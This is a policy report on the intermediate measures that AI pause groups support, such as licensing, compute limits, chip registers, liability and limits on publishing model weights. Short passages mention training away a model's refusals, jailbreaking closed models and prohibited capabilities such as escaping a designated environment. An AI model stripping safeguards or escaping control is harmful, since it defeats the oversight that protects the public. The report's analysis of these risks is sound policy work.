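# Near-term policy measures backed by groups that want AI development paused

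## Who wants AI development halted, and what counts as an intermediate measure

Since 2023, several advocacy organisations have campaigned to stop companies from building more powerful general-purpose AI. They mainly fear that a company will build a system more capable than any person before anyone knows how to control it, which could lead to human extinction. No government has ordered such a halt. In the meantime, most of these organisations also support lesser policies, such as laws or rules that require AI companies to publish safety plans or to pay for harm their models cause.

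In this report, a *pause group* is an organisation whose stated aim is to temporarily or permanently halt the development of more powerful general AI. An *intermediate measure* is a policy short of a halt that a pause group supports while it campaigns for a halt.

### What a halt would stop

An AI model consists largely of numbers, its *weights*, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot recall weights once strangers have copied them, so a later decision to halt would not stop people from running or altering models already released.

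A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually define frontier models by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the pause groups, gives these estimates in the *Summary* of its draft treaty.

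Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because very few companies produce the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model one year may miss some a few years later, unless somebody has the authority to lower it.

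### The groups and their final demands

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, began the public argument with an open letter in March 2023. The letter asked AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, Semafor noted in *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). In October 2025 FLI called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably and strong public support. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

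PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in May 2023. PauseAI (2024) asks for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A model counts as more powerful if it has over 10^12 parameters, if its training takes over 10^25 FLOP, or if its developers can expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Companies passed these thresholds long ago, and the pause would now forbid training runs that they carry out routinely. PauseAI accepts that controlling such systems may be impossible, in which case it wants nobody ever to train them. It would prefer to achieve the pause through a treaty, but its *Theory of Change* also describes a second route, in which Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, or a government with leverage over one of them, cuts off the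 supply of chips.

PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI, with its own leadership and approach. Holly Elmore founded it after the FLI letter, and it seeks an international treaty to pause frontier development. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, a short profile in her own words, Elmore says development could resume once representative oversight is in place and developers can go further safely. She had earlier said in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that "pause" meant an indefinite global pause. The two statements are consistent because a pause that lasts until conditions are met has no set end date.

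PauseAI UK is the British chapter of PauseAI and takes its main demand from the parent organisation. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), by the chapter's director, Joseph Miller, describes an international AI safety agency that would decide when developers may safely build more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system. The chapter generally defers to others, including MIRI, on treaty texts and enforcement details. Miller counted about 20 volunteers who work behind the scenes for more than three hours a month and perhaps 100 who turn up fairly reliably when asked, although a march that the chapter organised with other groups in February 2026 drew around 300 people.

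MIRI, in Berkeley, California, worked for most of its history on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. It changed course in 2024 and now informs policymakers and the public about the risks of frontier AI and the need for a global halt, according to its *Announcing* (2026). Four members of its staff drafted a treaty to show what a halt would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe. The United States and China would sign first. The draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. The 10^24 ceiling is a tenth of PauseAI's compute threshold, and repeating GPT-4's training would exceed it.

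This halt is also conditional, though it may be very long. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote that the research needed before lifting it might take decades.

ControlAI works mainly by briefing legislators in countries including Britain, Canada and the United States. It now campaigns only on extinction risk from superintelligence and demands an international ban on developing it. The mission statement in Miotti, Amadori and Alfour's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* gives no end date and no test for lifting the ban. This demand is narrower than PauseAI's, because companies could keep training larger models as long as they stayed short of superintelligence. The practical difference is smaller than that suggests. Miotti and colleagues accept that a ban would at minimum significantly slow improvements in general-purpose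 AI, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. The group estimates its chance of success at about 10 per cent on a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30 per cent on $500 million. These are guesses made in a funding appeal, but they show that even a pause group may think its final demand is unlikely to be met.

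Stop AI, from Oakland, California, is the only one of the seven groups that explicitly asks for a permanent ban. It practises non-violent civil disobedience, and police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter and more productive than any one human across all domains, and to destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4. It would start with models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and later lower the cap to 10^12. A single modern AI chip performs 10^12 operations in about a thousandth of a second, so the lower cap would rule out nearly every neural network in practical use, which goes well beyond anything the other groups propose. In the statement pinned to its social media page, Stop AI makes a narrower demand for a permanent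 global ban on superintelligence.

Whether a group wants a conditional or a permanent halt affects which lesser policies it can use. Running the test that would end a conditional halt takes a competent regulator, methods for evaluating models, and continued safety research. Stop AI doesn't need such a test, because it holds that no experiment could ever prove that AGI would stay safe forever. It does ask for a US federal agency on AI, but only one whose members already believe that controlling AGI is impossible.

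### The legal tools

*Licensing* means that a developer must make its case to a regulator and get permission before it trains or deploys a model, much as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. Licensing comes closest to a halt of the ordinary regulatory tools, since a regulator could impose one by refusing every application. A halt can also come before licensing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in the US Congress from Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models.

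A *transparency law* requires much less. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to go ahead. Any change depends on what outsiders do with the information.

*Liability* rules determine who pays after harm occurs. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show that the developer was careless. Under *strict liability*, the developer pays however careful it was. Both rules influence a company's behavior in advance through the damages it expects to owe. They are therefore least effective against human extinction, the disaster that pause groups fear most, because no courts or claimants would remain.

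In a federal system, *preemption* means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. One act of Congress could therefore cancel safety laws that campaigners had won state by state. The dispute over preemption does not follow party lines neatly. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that the Texas state senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, has argued against the White House's preemption plans, saying that states must keep their power to pass AI laws.

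### Three jobs for a partial measure

The same people often call for both a halt to AI development and regulation of it. Demonstrators outside OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 wanted a freeze on AI development and more thoughtful rules from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). A month later, hundreds of people marched through London for a pause, and the organisers, PauseAI UK, called for stricter regulation, Anadolu Agency reported in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. For a group that ultimately wants a halt, a lesser policy can be useful in three ways, and one policy may be useful in more than one way.

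An intermediate measure can slow AI development directly. PauseAI, for example, proposes a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, which it lists among the measures that would slow progress towards superintelligence. Developers would lose a large part of the text and images they train on.

A policy can also build the capacity needed for a halt. To enforce a limit on training, a government has to know where the large stocks of chips are, get inspectors into the buildings, find out what the chips are doing and have the legal power to turn them off. Barnett and Scher call this capacity an "Off Switch" and distinguish it from the "Halt", the decision to use it. They argue that people who disagree about halting AI should still be able to agree that humanity ought to have the means to do it. There is some sign of this agreement among developers. MIRI quotes a June 2026 post in which Anthropic,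 a maker of frontier models, wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

A register of AI chips is the obvious example. MIRI sketches a path to a treaty in which the United States and China first track the chips on their own territory and share limited information, then warn each other before major training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The finished treaty would require every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025), to be moved into monitored facilities. Inspectors could hardly enforce this without a list of where the chips were.

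Intermediate measures can also help win political support. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its public safety commitments. Holding a company to a promise about testing does not by itself slow AI development. Miller values the letter because it helped establish the chapter's voice in British AI policy, and several of the MPs who signed it later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that the chapter had helped organise. The chapter may likewise push for policies such as stronger developer liability both because they make AI safer and because they can add to its influence or credibility. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Miller points out the timing, which is suggestive but does not show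 that the letter was the cause.

A ban on superintelligence in a single country is hard to classify, because it is a halt within that country's borders but most pause groups would not regard their work as done. The campaign around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the hardest line on this. Its page *March to Stop Superintelligence* says a ban in only one country would not be useful, because development would continue elsewhere. ControlAI still drafts national bans, as a first step towards an international agreement. This report counts a national ban as an intermediate measure, though a very large one, because the final demand is international.

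The groups also disagree about how intermediate measures relate to a halt. MIRI's sketch treats small steps as preparation for one. PauseAI US says on its fundraising page, *PauseAI US*, that it expects most of its good effect to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and the public will seriously discuss, so that more moderate safety measures become possible even without a treaty. Miotti and colleagues are warier of such measures. They expect pressure for half-measures from many directions, and they think that awareness of anything vaguer than extinction risk leads to weak policies that would not stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

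This raises the questions of how a group that wants a halt chooses which lesser policies to endorse and devote volunteers' time to, and whether those policies, once governments adopt them, make a halt more or less likely. A chip register might become the first working part of a moratorium, or governments might cite it as a reason not to impose one.

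## 2023 to 2025: the first lists of measures and the demand for licensing

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed its open letter of March 2023 mainly to AI companies and gave governments only a short list of suggestions. On 12 April, FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) set out seven recommendations for governments. Later proposals from PauseAI and ControlAI kept several of its ideas, above all that governments should control access to computing power and approve models before companies release them.

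### Seven recommendations for six months

FLI wanted governments to act on the list whether or not companies agreed to pause. It conceded that six months might be too short to finish the work, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while governments started. The brief has no timetable, and some of the seven measures could have done much more within the six months than others.

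Controlling computing power is the measure most closely connected to a halt. FLI wanted governments to require a full risk assessment before companies could use large amounts of specialised compute. Governments would monitor data centres, and sellers of chips and cloud computing would have to check their customers' identities. Software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Within six months, a government could have located the main clusters and checked whether companies were keeping to the pause, but the chip alerts would have taken longer. After the pause, every large training run would have needed an assessment before it began. The United States had required licences to export many advanced chips since October 2022, but only for certain destinations, so the licences did not show officials who was accumulating chips inside the country.

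FLI also proposed that outside auditors certify general-purpose models before deployment. The auditors would test for risks such as use in weapons, and the developer would have to show that it had reduced the risks and disclose those that remained. A pause would leave time to accredit auditors and agree on tests, because there would be no new frontier models to certify. After the pause, certification would work much like a licence, except that an accredited auditor would make the decision.

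FLI wanted national agencies to decide which systems needed oversight, order impact assessments, record AI accidents and act on the risks they found. Founding one in six months would have been fast. In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu had only announced a bill for a commission that would work towards a regulator.

Two of FLI's recommendations, strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems and more public money for safety research, would have mattered mostly after the pause. The research would help meet FLI's condition for ending the pause, which was that companies could ensure their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. FLI estimated that there were about 100 full-time AI safety researchers worldwide, while private investment in AI had reached nearly $100 billion in 2022. It also wanted any national AI laboratories to devote at least a quarter of their resources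 to technical safety projects.

The remaining two recommendations had little to do with the speed of development, and governments could have adopted them without a pause. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, FLI asked governments to require a hidden mark in every model's weights. A company could use the mark to identify and sue a leaker, but not to recover the copies. The last recommendation covered labels for AI-generated content, disclosure when a person is talking to a chatbot, and a duty of loyalty for AI systems that give financial or legal advice.

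### PauseAI's proposal and its versions

PauseAI centred its plan on a regulator's permission. In the October 2024 version, it calls for an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before training any model above a certain size. PauseAI suggests 1 billion parameters, a low threshold given that OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019. Developers would need approval again before deployment, after testers had looked for dangerous capabilities. The plan would pause development of models above the level of GPT-4 and license weaker ones.

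Under the heading "Other measures that effectively slow down", PauseAI adds two measures that a single country could adopt without waiting for a treaty. One is a ban on training AI systems on copyrighted material, which PauseAI also expects to help with copyright problems and slow the growth of inequality. The proposal leaves open whether developers could still use works whose owners had agreed. If they could, the richest companies would buy permission, while smaller competitors might have to stop. A ban covering all AI training would also apply regardless of a system's capability, so it would include narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, which PauseAI says its training limits do not target.

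The other measure would make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models. It would slow development less directly than the copyright ban, by giving companies a reason to test more before they release anything.

PauseAI also considers a future in which someone could train a superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on an ordinary computer. Chip tracking would then fail, so PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and limiting improvements in hardware. Limits on publication would face a serious legal obstacle in the United States, because courts presume that a government order stopping publication in advance violates the First Amendment unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A requirement to get approval for training is easier to defend in court, and its main difficulties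 come from the procedures agencies must follow when they make rules.

In the February 2025 version, PauseAI replaced the comparison with GPT-4 in its definition of a forbidden model. The new criterion was an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86 per cent. The limits on parameters and compute stayed the same. A regulator can check a test score more easily than it can judge whether one model is more capable than another, but the new rule also covers cheaply trained models that score well on the test.

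PauseAI changed how it proposed to get a treaty at the same time. In 2024 it had wanted an AI safety summit to produce a treaty that all members of the United Nations would sign. By February 2025 three summits had produced no legally binding result, and PauseAI asked for a faster process that involved the United States and China and that no single country could veto. It did not change the copyright and liability measures.

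In its April 2026 text, PauseAI names its regulator the AI Safety Agency and includes the veto over superhuman systems that PauseAI UK describes. The veto would let a large enough coalition of countries block even a safe system, for instance because they objected to the values its developers gave it. Earlier versions compared limits on publishing algorithms to bans on illegal pornography, but this one compares them to limits on dangerous research in biosecurity, which PauseAI says have worked quite well.

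In an organisational charter from March 2026, PauseAI (2026) gives yet another end point, asking for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place. Governments could agree on standards before anyone knew how to build a safe superintelligence, so this condition is easier to meet than the one in the proposal, unless the standards require proof of safety.

### How a licence would work

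The most detailed early account of licensing came from outside the pause groups. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers. The paper treats licensing as one option among several. As evidence of public support, it cites an American poll from January 2022 in which 52 per cent favoured having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that put support at 70 per cent.

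Licensing begins with an application from the developer. A government can require the application before training, before deployment, or at both points, and it can license either the company or the activity. The legal publication Lawfare describes a single licence that a developer would obtain before starting work and keep only by meeting further requirements during training and deployment. In AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, a flowchart for developers, a company assesses a model's risk and, if the risk is high, seeks permission to develop it from a national regulator or through a recognised peer review.

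Most licensed industries, such as drug manufacturing, need a licence before a product goes on sale. Anderljung and colleagues argue that this may be too late for AI, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use a powerful model internally without ever selling it. There are precedents for earlier control. American aircraft designers need a special certificate to test an experimental plane, and laboratories must register with the government before they handle certain dangerous germs and toxins.

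The applicant then has to supply evidence. For a training licence, this could include proof that the company can protect its models from theft and has assessed the risks of the planned run. For a deployment licence, the regulator would want to know what dangerous capabilities the finished model has and how reliably it does what its developer intends, with outside experts checking the company's tests. The developer could present all this as a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, as already happens in nuclear regulation.

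In a full licensing system, the regulator decides whether and how a developer may deploy a model. Anderljung and colleagues sketch a range of outcomes. The developer could freely release a model with no severe risks. If the tests were inconclusive, it might have to keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for problems for, say, 12 months. It might offer a model with some dangerous uses only to customers whose identity it had checked. If a model posed severe risks that nobody could reduce with enough confidence, the developer should not deploy it.

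If a regulator refuses a licence to deploy a model, the developer still has the model and would have to guard its weights against theft. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the developer consider deleting them. Refusing a licence before training avoids this problem, because no dangerous model exists yet. A regulator can also withdraw a licence later if the company breaks its conditions.

Anderljung and colleagues recommended licensing only for the riskiest AI activities, and only where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could overburden developers. Pause groups disagreed mainly about when licensing should start. They wanted it to be compulsory at once, with a very high standard for approval.

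### From FLI's safety levels to ControlAI's three licences

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) turned the idea into a scheme just before the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. FLI's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) divides AI systems into four levels, ASL-1 to ASL-4. A system falls into a level if it reaches either the compute figure or the capability described for that level.

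| Level | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Negligible potential for harm, such as a chess program | No requirement | No requirement |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous capabilities | Registration with a national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
| ASL-3 | 10^26 FLOP, or a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse | National approval of a safety plan | National approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
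| ASL-4 | 10^27 FLOP, or the potential to enable AGI | International approval of a safety plan | International certification of a formal proof that the model is safe |

FLI took the names of the levels and part of the capability tests from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments. Under that policy, Anthropic could continue as long as it considered its own work safe. FLI wanted governments to decide, and wanted an immediate pause on every system that did not yet meet the standards. For the Paris AI summit of February 2025, FLI again proposed tiers with stricter standards for riskier systems, partly so that governments would not overregulate less risky ones (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

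ControlAI made licensing part of a much longer halt. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass national laws, then set up international institutions to stop rivals from breaking away, and only after that work on powerful AI that people could control. National regulators could shut down training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

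ControlAI condensed the national part into a few pages for American lawmakers. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that studied and tested advanced models, into an independent agency that issues three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and for shutting the system down. A data centre or cloud company would need a compute licence if its machines can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the application's purpose. Approval would be automatic for applications that closely resemble existing ones and add no significant capabilities.

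The first two licences support each other. A capacity of 10^17 operations per second is roughly that of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre of that size, running nonstop at full speed, would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore hardly train a model above the limit in secret without using a data centre that also needed a licence, unless it split the work among many small sites.

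Both limits count training compute, so they do not account for capability gained after training, for instance by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. ControlAI partly addresses this with application licences and a list of capabilities that it would prohibit even in models below the thresholds: surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping from a designated environment, and improving other AI systems. It would also prohibit developing any system without a robust safety case for its dangerous capabilities.

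The rule against AI that improves AI is hard to define. *A Narrow Path* applies it to systems that developers produce through mathematical optimisation, not to code that people write, so that ordinary software stays legal. But developers train every large language model this way, including the models behind ChatGPT, so the rule, read literally, would stop AI researchers from using chatbots to write their code.

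In a version of the brief for other countries, ControlAI adds that a regulator could delete the systems of a developer that broke these prohibitions and pursue criminal charges against the developer. ControlAI also submitted its American plan to the White House on 14 March 2025, in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), when the administration was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. The Action Plan, published that July, contained no licensing system.

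### When a licence becomes a halt

A licensing law halts development if no applicant can meet the standard. FLI's top level would do this, because a developer would need a formal proof that its model was controllable and aligned with human values, and no company has produced one for a frontier model. FLI nevertheless closed its policy paper with the words "let's not pause AI" and asked companies to stop training ever-larger models until they met the standards. For a model at the top level, that request amounts to a pause, at least until someone finds a method of proof. The distinction FLI wanted to make was that systems at lower levels could go ahead.

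A licensing law can also block systems without the regulator rejecting any, if it leaves the decision to a body that cannot agree. FLI wanted the UN Security Council to approve systems at the top level until an international AI agency existed, which would have let any of the council's five permanent members block one.

ControlAI's scheme combines a halt with licensing. A developer can in principle get a licence to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, but no licence is available for superintelligence. How far development could go short of superintelligence depends on how strong a safety case the regulator requires. If it accepted modest evidence, companies would continue much as before under supervision. If it demanded strong evidence of control, it would probably have to reject most frontier models, since ControlAI itself maintains that nobody knows how to control AGI.

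Chips could enforce the same idea automatically. Keep the Future Human (2025), an essay by the FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre, describes hardware that runs only for an approved amount of time or computation and then needs new permission. With small enough allowances, a model would need almost continuous relicensing and would stop if the authority did nothing, whereas under an ordinary licence a regulator has to notice a problem and act before anything stops.

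A licensing system can still allow development to continue by default. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which government safety institutes would inspect large projects and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Work would continue until the inspectors objected. Pause groups generally want development stopped until a developer has shown that it can continue safely. This difference in who has to prove what matters more here than whether the system is called licensing.

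### How far other plans were from a halt

FLI published its safety levels together with a scorecard that compared 17 proposals on 12 criteria. The proposals ranged from an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, which rejects nearly all regulation, to Eliezer Yudkowsky's call in *Time* magazine to shut down all large training runs. The table below shows some of the results, with the number of criteria FLI thought each proposal met in the last column.

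| Proposal | Registration | Developer must show safety | Numerical risk limits | Compute limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | No | No | No | 5 |
| President Biden's executive order | Yes | No | No | No | 6 |
| Chinese AI policy | Yes | No | No | No | 7 |
| EU AI Act compromise text | Yes | Yes | No | No | 8 |
| FLI's Safety Standards Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 11 |
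| PauseAI's proposal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 11 |
| Yudkowsky's shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 |

Governments had gone further than the companies' voluntary commitments, but only as far as requiring registration or, in Europe, requiring developers to demonstrate safety. No government plan on the list limited compute or set a number for acceptable risk. Only four of the 17 proposals limited compute: PauseAI's, Yudkowsky's, an open letter calling for an AI treaty, and a draft treaty called TAISC.

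The totals make the plans look more similar than they are. FLI's policy and Yudkowsky's shutdown proposal differ by one point, for compute limits, but only FLI's would let a developer that meets the standards train a model of any size. Not calling for AI to replace humanity is also worth one point, which 16 of the 17 proposals earned. FLI chose the criteria and scored its own plan, so its high mark is weak evidence of quality. The individual answers are more useful because they show which steps governments had not been willing to take.

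### Who would benefit, and who would regulate

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had given feedback on the ideas in *Frontier AI Regulation* and came out against licensing within days of its publication. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail to make AI safe and would concentrate power in the approved companies and the governments that approve them, because nobody else would have the strongest models. Howard held that society needs wide access to the technology to defend itself.

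*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* argues that proposals by Anthropic would give the company a commercial advantage. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and outside testers. A law requiring all of this would make the expense an obstacle for competitors, and customers would pay more if it delayed or excluded cheaper products. The essay's example is the open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.2, which costs $1.40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to it, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

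Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies, and they suggest subsidies to help smaller ones comply. High thresholds also help, since only startups that train frontier models would need a training licence, but they do little for a startup that wants to compete at the frontier. Pause groups answer that a halt would stop OpenAI and Anthropic along with everyone else. This is only partly convincing, because if companies could keep selling their existing models while nobody could train better ones, the companies leading when the halt began would stay ahead for as long as it lasted.

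Any licensing system risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, and the risk is greater where companies know far more than officials. Anderljung and colleagues recommend involving many interest groups in writing the rules, relying on independent experts, and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. These precautions are harder to apply while companies hold so much of the knowledge about testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed American framework, points out that there are still no agreed methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Under the framework, a government centre would develop these methods later, together with the companies whose models it would measure.

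ControlAI's plan for funding its agency adds to the problem. The agency could be funded by fees from the companies it regulates, as the US Food and Drug Administration partly is, and ControlAI says this would ensure prompt action. Congress did introduce fees for new drugs in 1992 to speed up reviews. But an AI regulator is also supposed to be able to refuse applications, and depending on fees would discourage it from doing so, because it would lose income if it refused so many that companies stopped applying.

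There is also disagreement about whether a safety institute should issue licences. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that Britain's institute be independent but not become a regulator, because that would risk its standing as a trusted technical body. A company may be more willing to show its unreleased models to researchers than to officials who can forbid their sale. Keeping the institute separate from the regulator would protect that trust, but the institute would then have no power to stop a dangerous model, despite its expertise.

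ControlAI chose to combine them and protect the agency from politics in other ways. Commissioners from both parties would serve staggered terms, with neither party holding more than a bare majority, and the agency would sit outside the Department of Commerce. ControlAI acknowledged that Congress might prefer to keep it in the department.

This kind of independence would be difficult to reproduce in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and local officials have reasons to protect successful companies. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. China's nuclear regulators also answer to the party, but they are competent and admit IAEA inspectors. This arrangement may be a more realistic model for an AI treaty than an agency free of political control.

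ControlAI wanted to turn the American institute into an independent regulator. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce instead renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it inside the department. Its mandate is to work with companies on voluntary testing, and it has no power to issue licenses.

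## From September 2023: limits on releasing model weights

Under the licensing plans of 2023, a regulator would have examined a finished model before its release. Meanwhile, Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama language models for anyone to download. On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office to demand that it stop releasing them.

### The protest outside Meta

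Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, announced the protest ten days in advance. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) asked Meta to stop publishing weights, take the risks of AI seriously and take responsibility for harm caused by its models. She told the press that governments should regulate AI like medicines or aircraft, so that AI is safe before it is released, according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). In effect, she wanted companies to need a licence to publish a model.

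Elmore singled out Meta because it was the only leading developer that planned to keep publishing its model weights. The others could still withdraw a model if it turned out to be dangerous. She also wanted to stop OpenAI and Google from training their models, which were stronger than Meta's.

The narrower demand also attracted people who did not want a pause. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Elmore's post planned to attend the protest despite being "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now". Elmore thought the protest would be a success with even a dozen people if the press came, since earlier PauseAI protests with fewer than ten people had appeared in Wired and The Guardian.

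In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, Elmore called the protest "kind of an experiment" in building a broader coalition. She had already found the message harder to get across than she expected, because even knowledgeable people needed a long explanation of why publishing weights was a problem. At first she had also accused Meta of wrongly calling Llama open source, but she removed the accusation after readers objected that it sounded like a complaint that Meta shared too little. She planned to return to calling for a pause at her next several events, since people can support a pause for many reasons.

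### Can anyone take a model back?

Opponents of publishing weights argue that nobody can recall them, that users can remove the safeguards, and that a later halt would not affect existing copies.

Meta's first Llama model is good evidence that nobody can recall weights once they are out. Meta shared it only with researchers in February 2023, but someone leaked the weights within weeks (beSpacific, *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, an extract from IEEE Spectrum). Guzman (2023) wrote in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that anyone could then download the model, alter it and use it however they wanted.

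A developer that keeps its model weights private can still restrict access later. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government later lifted the restrictions (Chan 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). Neither the restrictions nor their removal would have had much effect if the weights had been public.

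A government could still order companies to stop using a published model, and most would probably obey. But officials would have trouble finding every copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's Select Committee on China, warned that companies can adapt a model, rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A ban would be even less effective against criminals, who would not obey it.

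The claim about safeguards is also well supported. Someone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals and can also run it without the filters that a company may put on its own website. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards from the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

In 2023 some users did not have to remove Llama 2's safeguards, because Meta had also published a version without safety training. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that it made no sense to talk about removing safeguards from a model that had none. Elmore had not known about this version and promised to correct her wording, though the correction helped her case.

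People also trick closed models into answering dangerous requests, but the company can notice, close the account and fix the weakness. It cannot do this for a copy on somebody else's computer. Removing refusals only helps an attacker if the model knows something dangerous. One forum commenter doubted that a model trained without data from real laboratories would help a terrorist more than Google would. Developers could therefore leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data. This would be harder for hacking, because a model that is good at writing software is usually also good at finding flaws in it.

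A halt could limit how widely people used a published model, but it could not eliminate the model. Governments therefore could not fully meet Stop AI's demand that they destroy every model at GPT-4's level. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about a terabyte, and 16 H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so somebody could run a very large published model without exceeding the limit. Running thousands of copies, or training the model much further, would take far more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

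Keeping weights secret would only delay the technology's spread. MIRI (2024) told the US government that cheaper chips and better algorithms would allow more and more developers to train models as capable as the closed models of the day, and that some of them would share the results. A group that wants a halt would therefore still have to win one during that delay.

### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism came from people who were also worried about advanced AI. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the models of 2023 were nowhere near dangerous in the sense that most AI safety researchers meant, and expected the Llama releases so far to do more good than harm. The commenter argued that if campaigners called these models unsafe, people could use the false alarms to discredit proposals against extinction risk five or ten years later. Elmore answered that the models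 were already unsafe because of what people could do with them, and that later ones would be worse. Another commenter, who had worked in animal advocacy, argued that the public would not notice the distinction and that careful wording mattered more in drafting laws.

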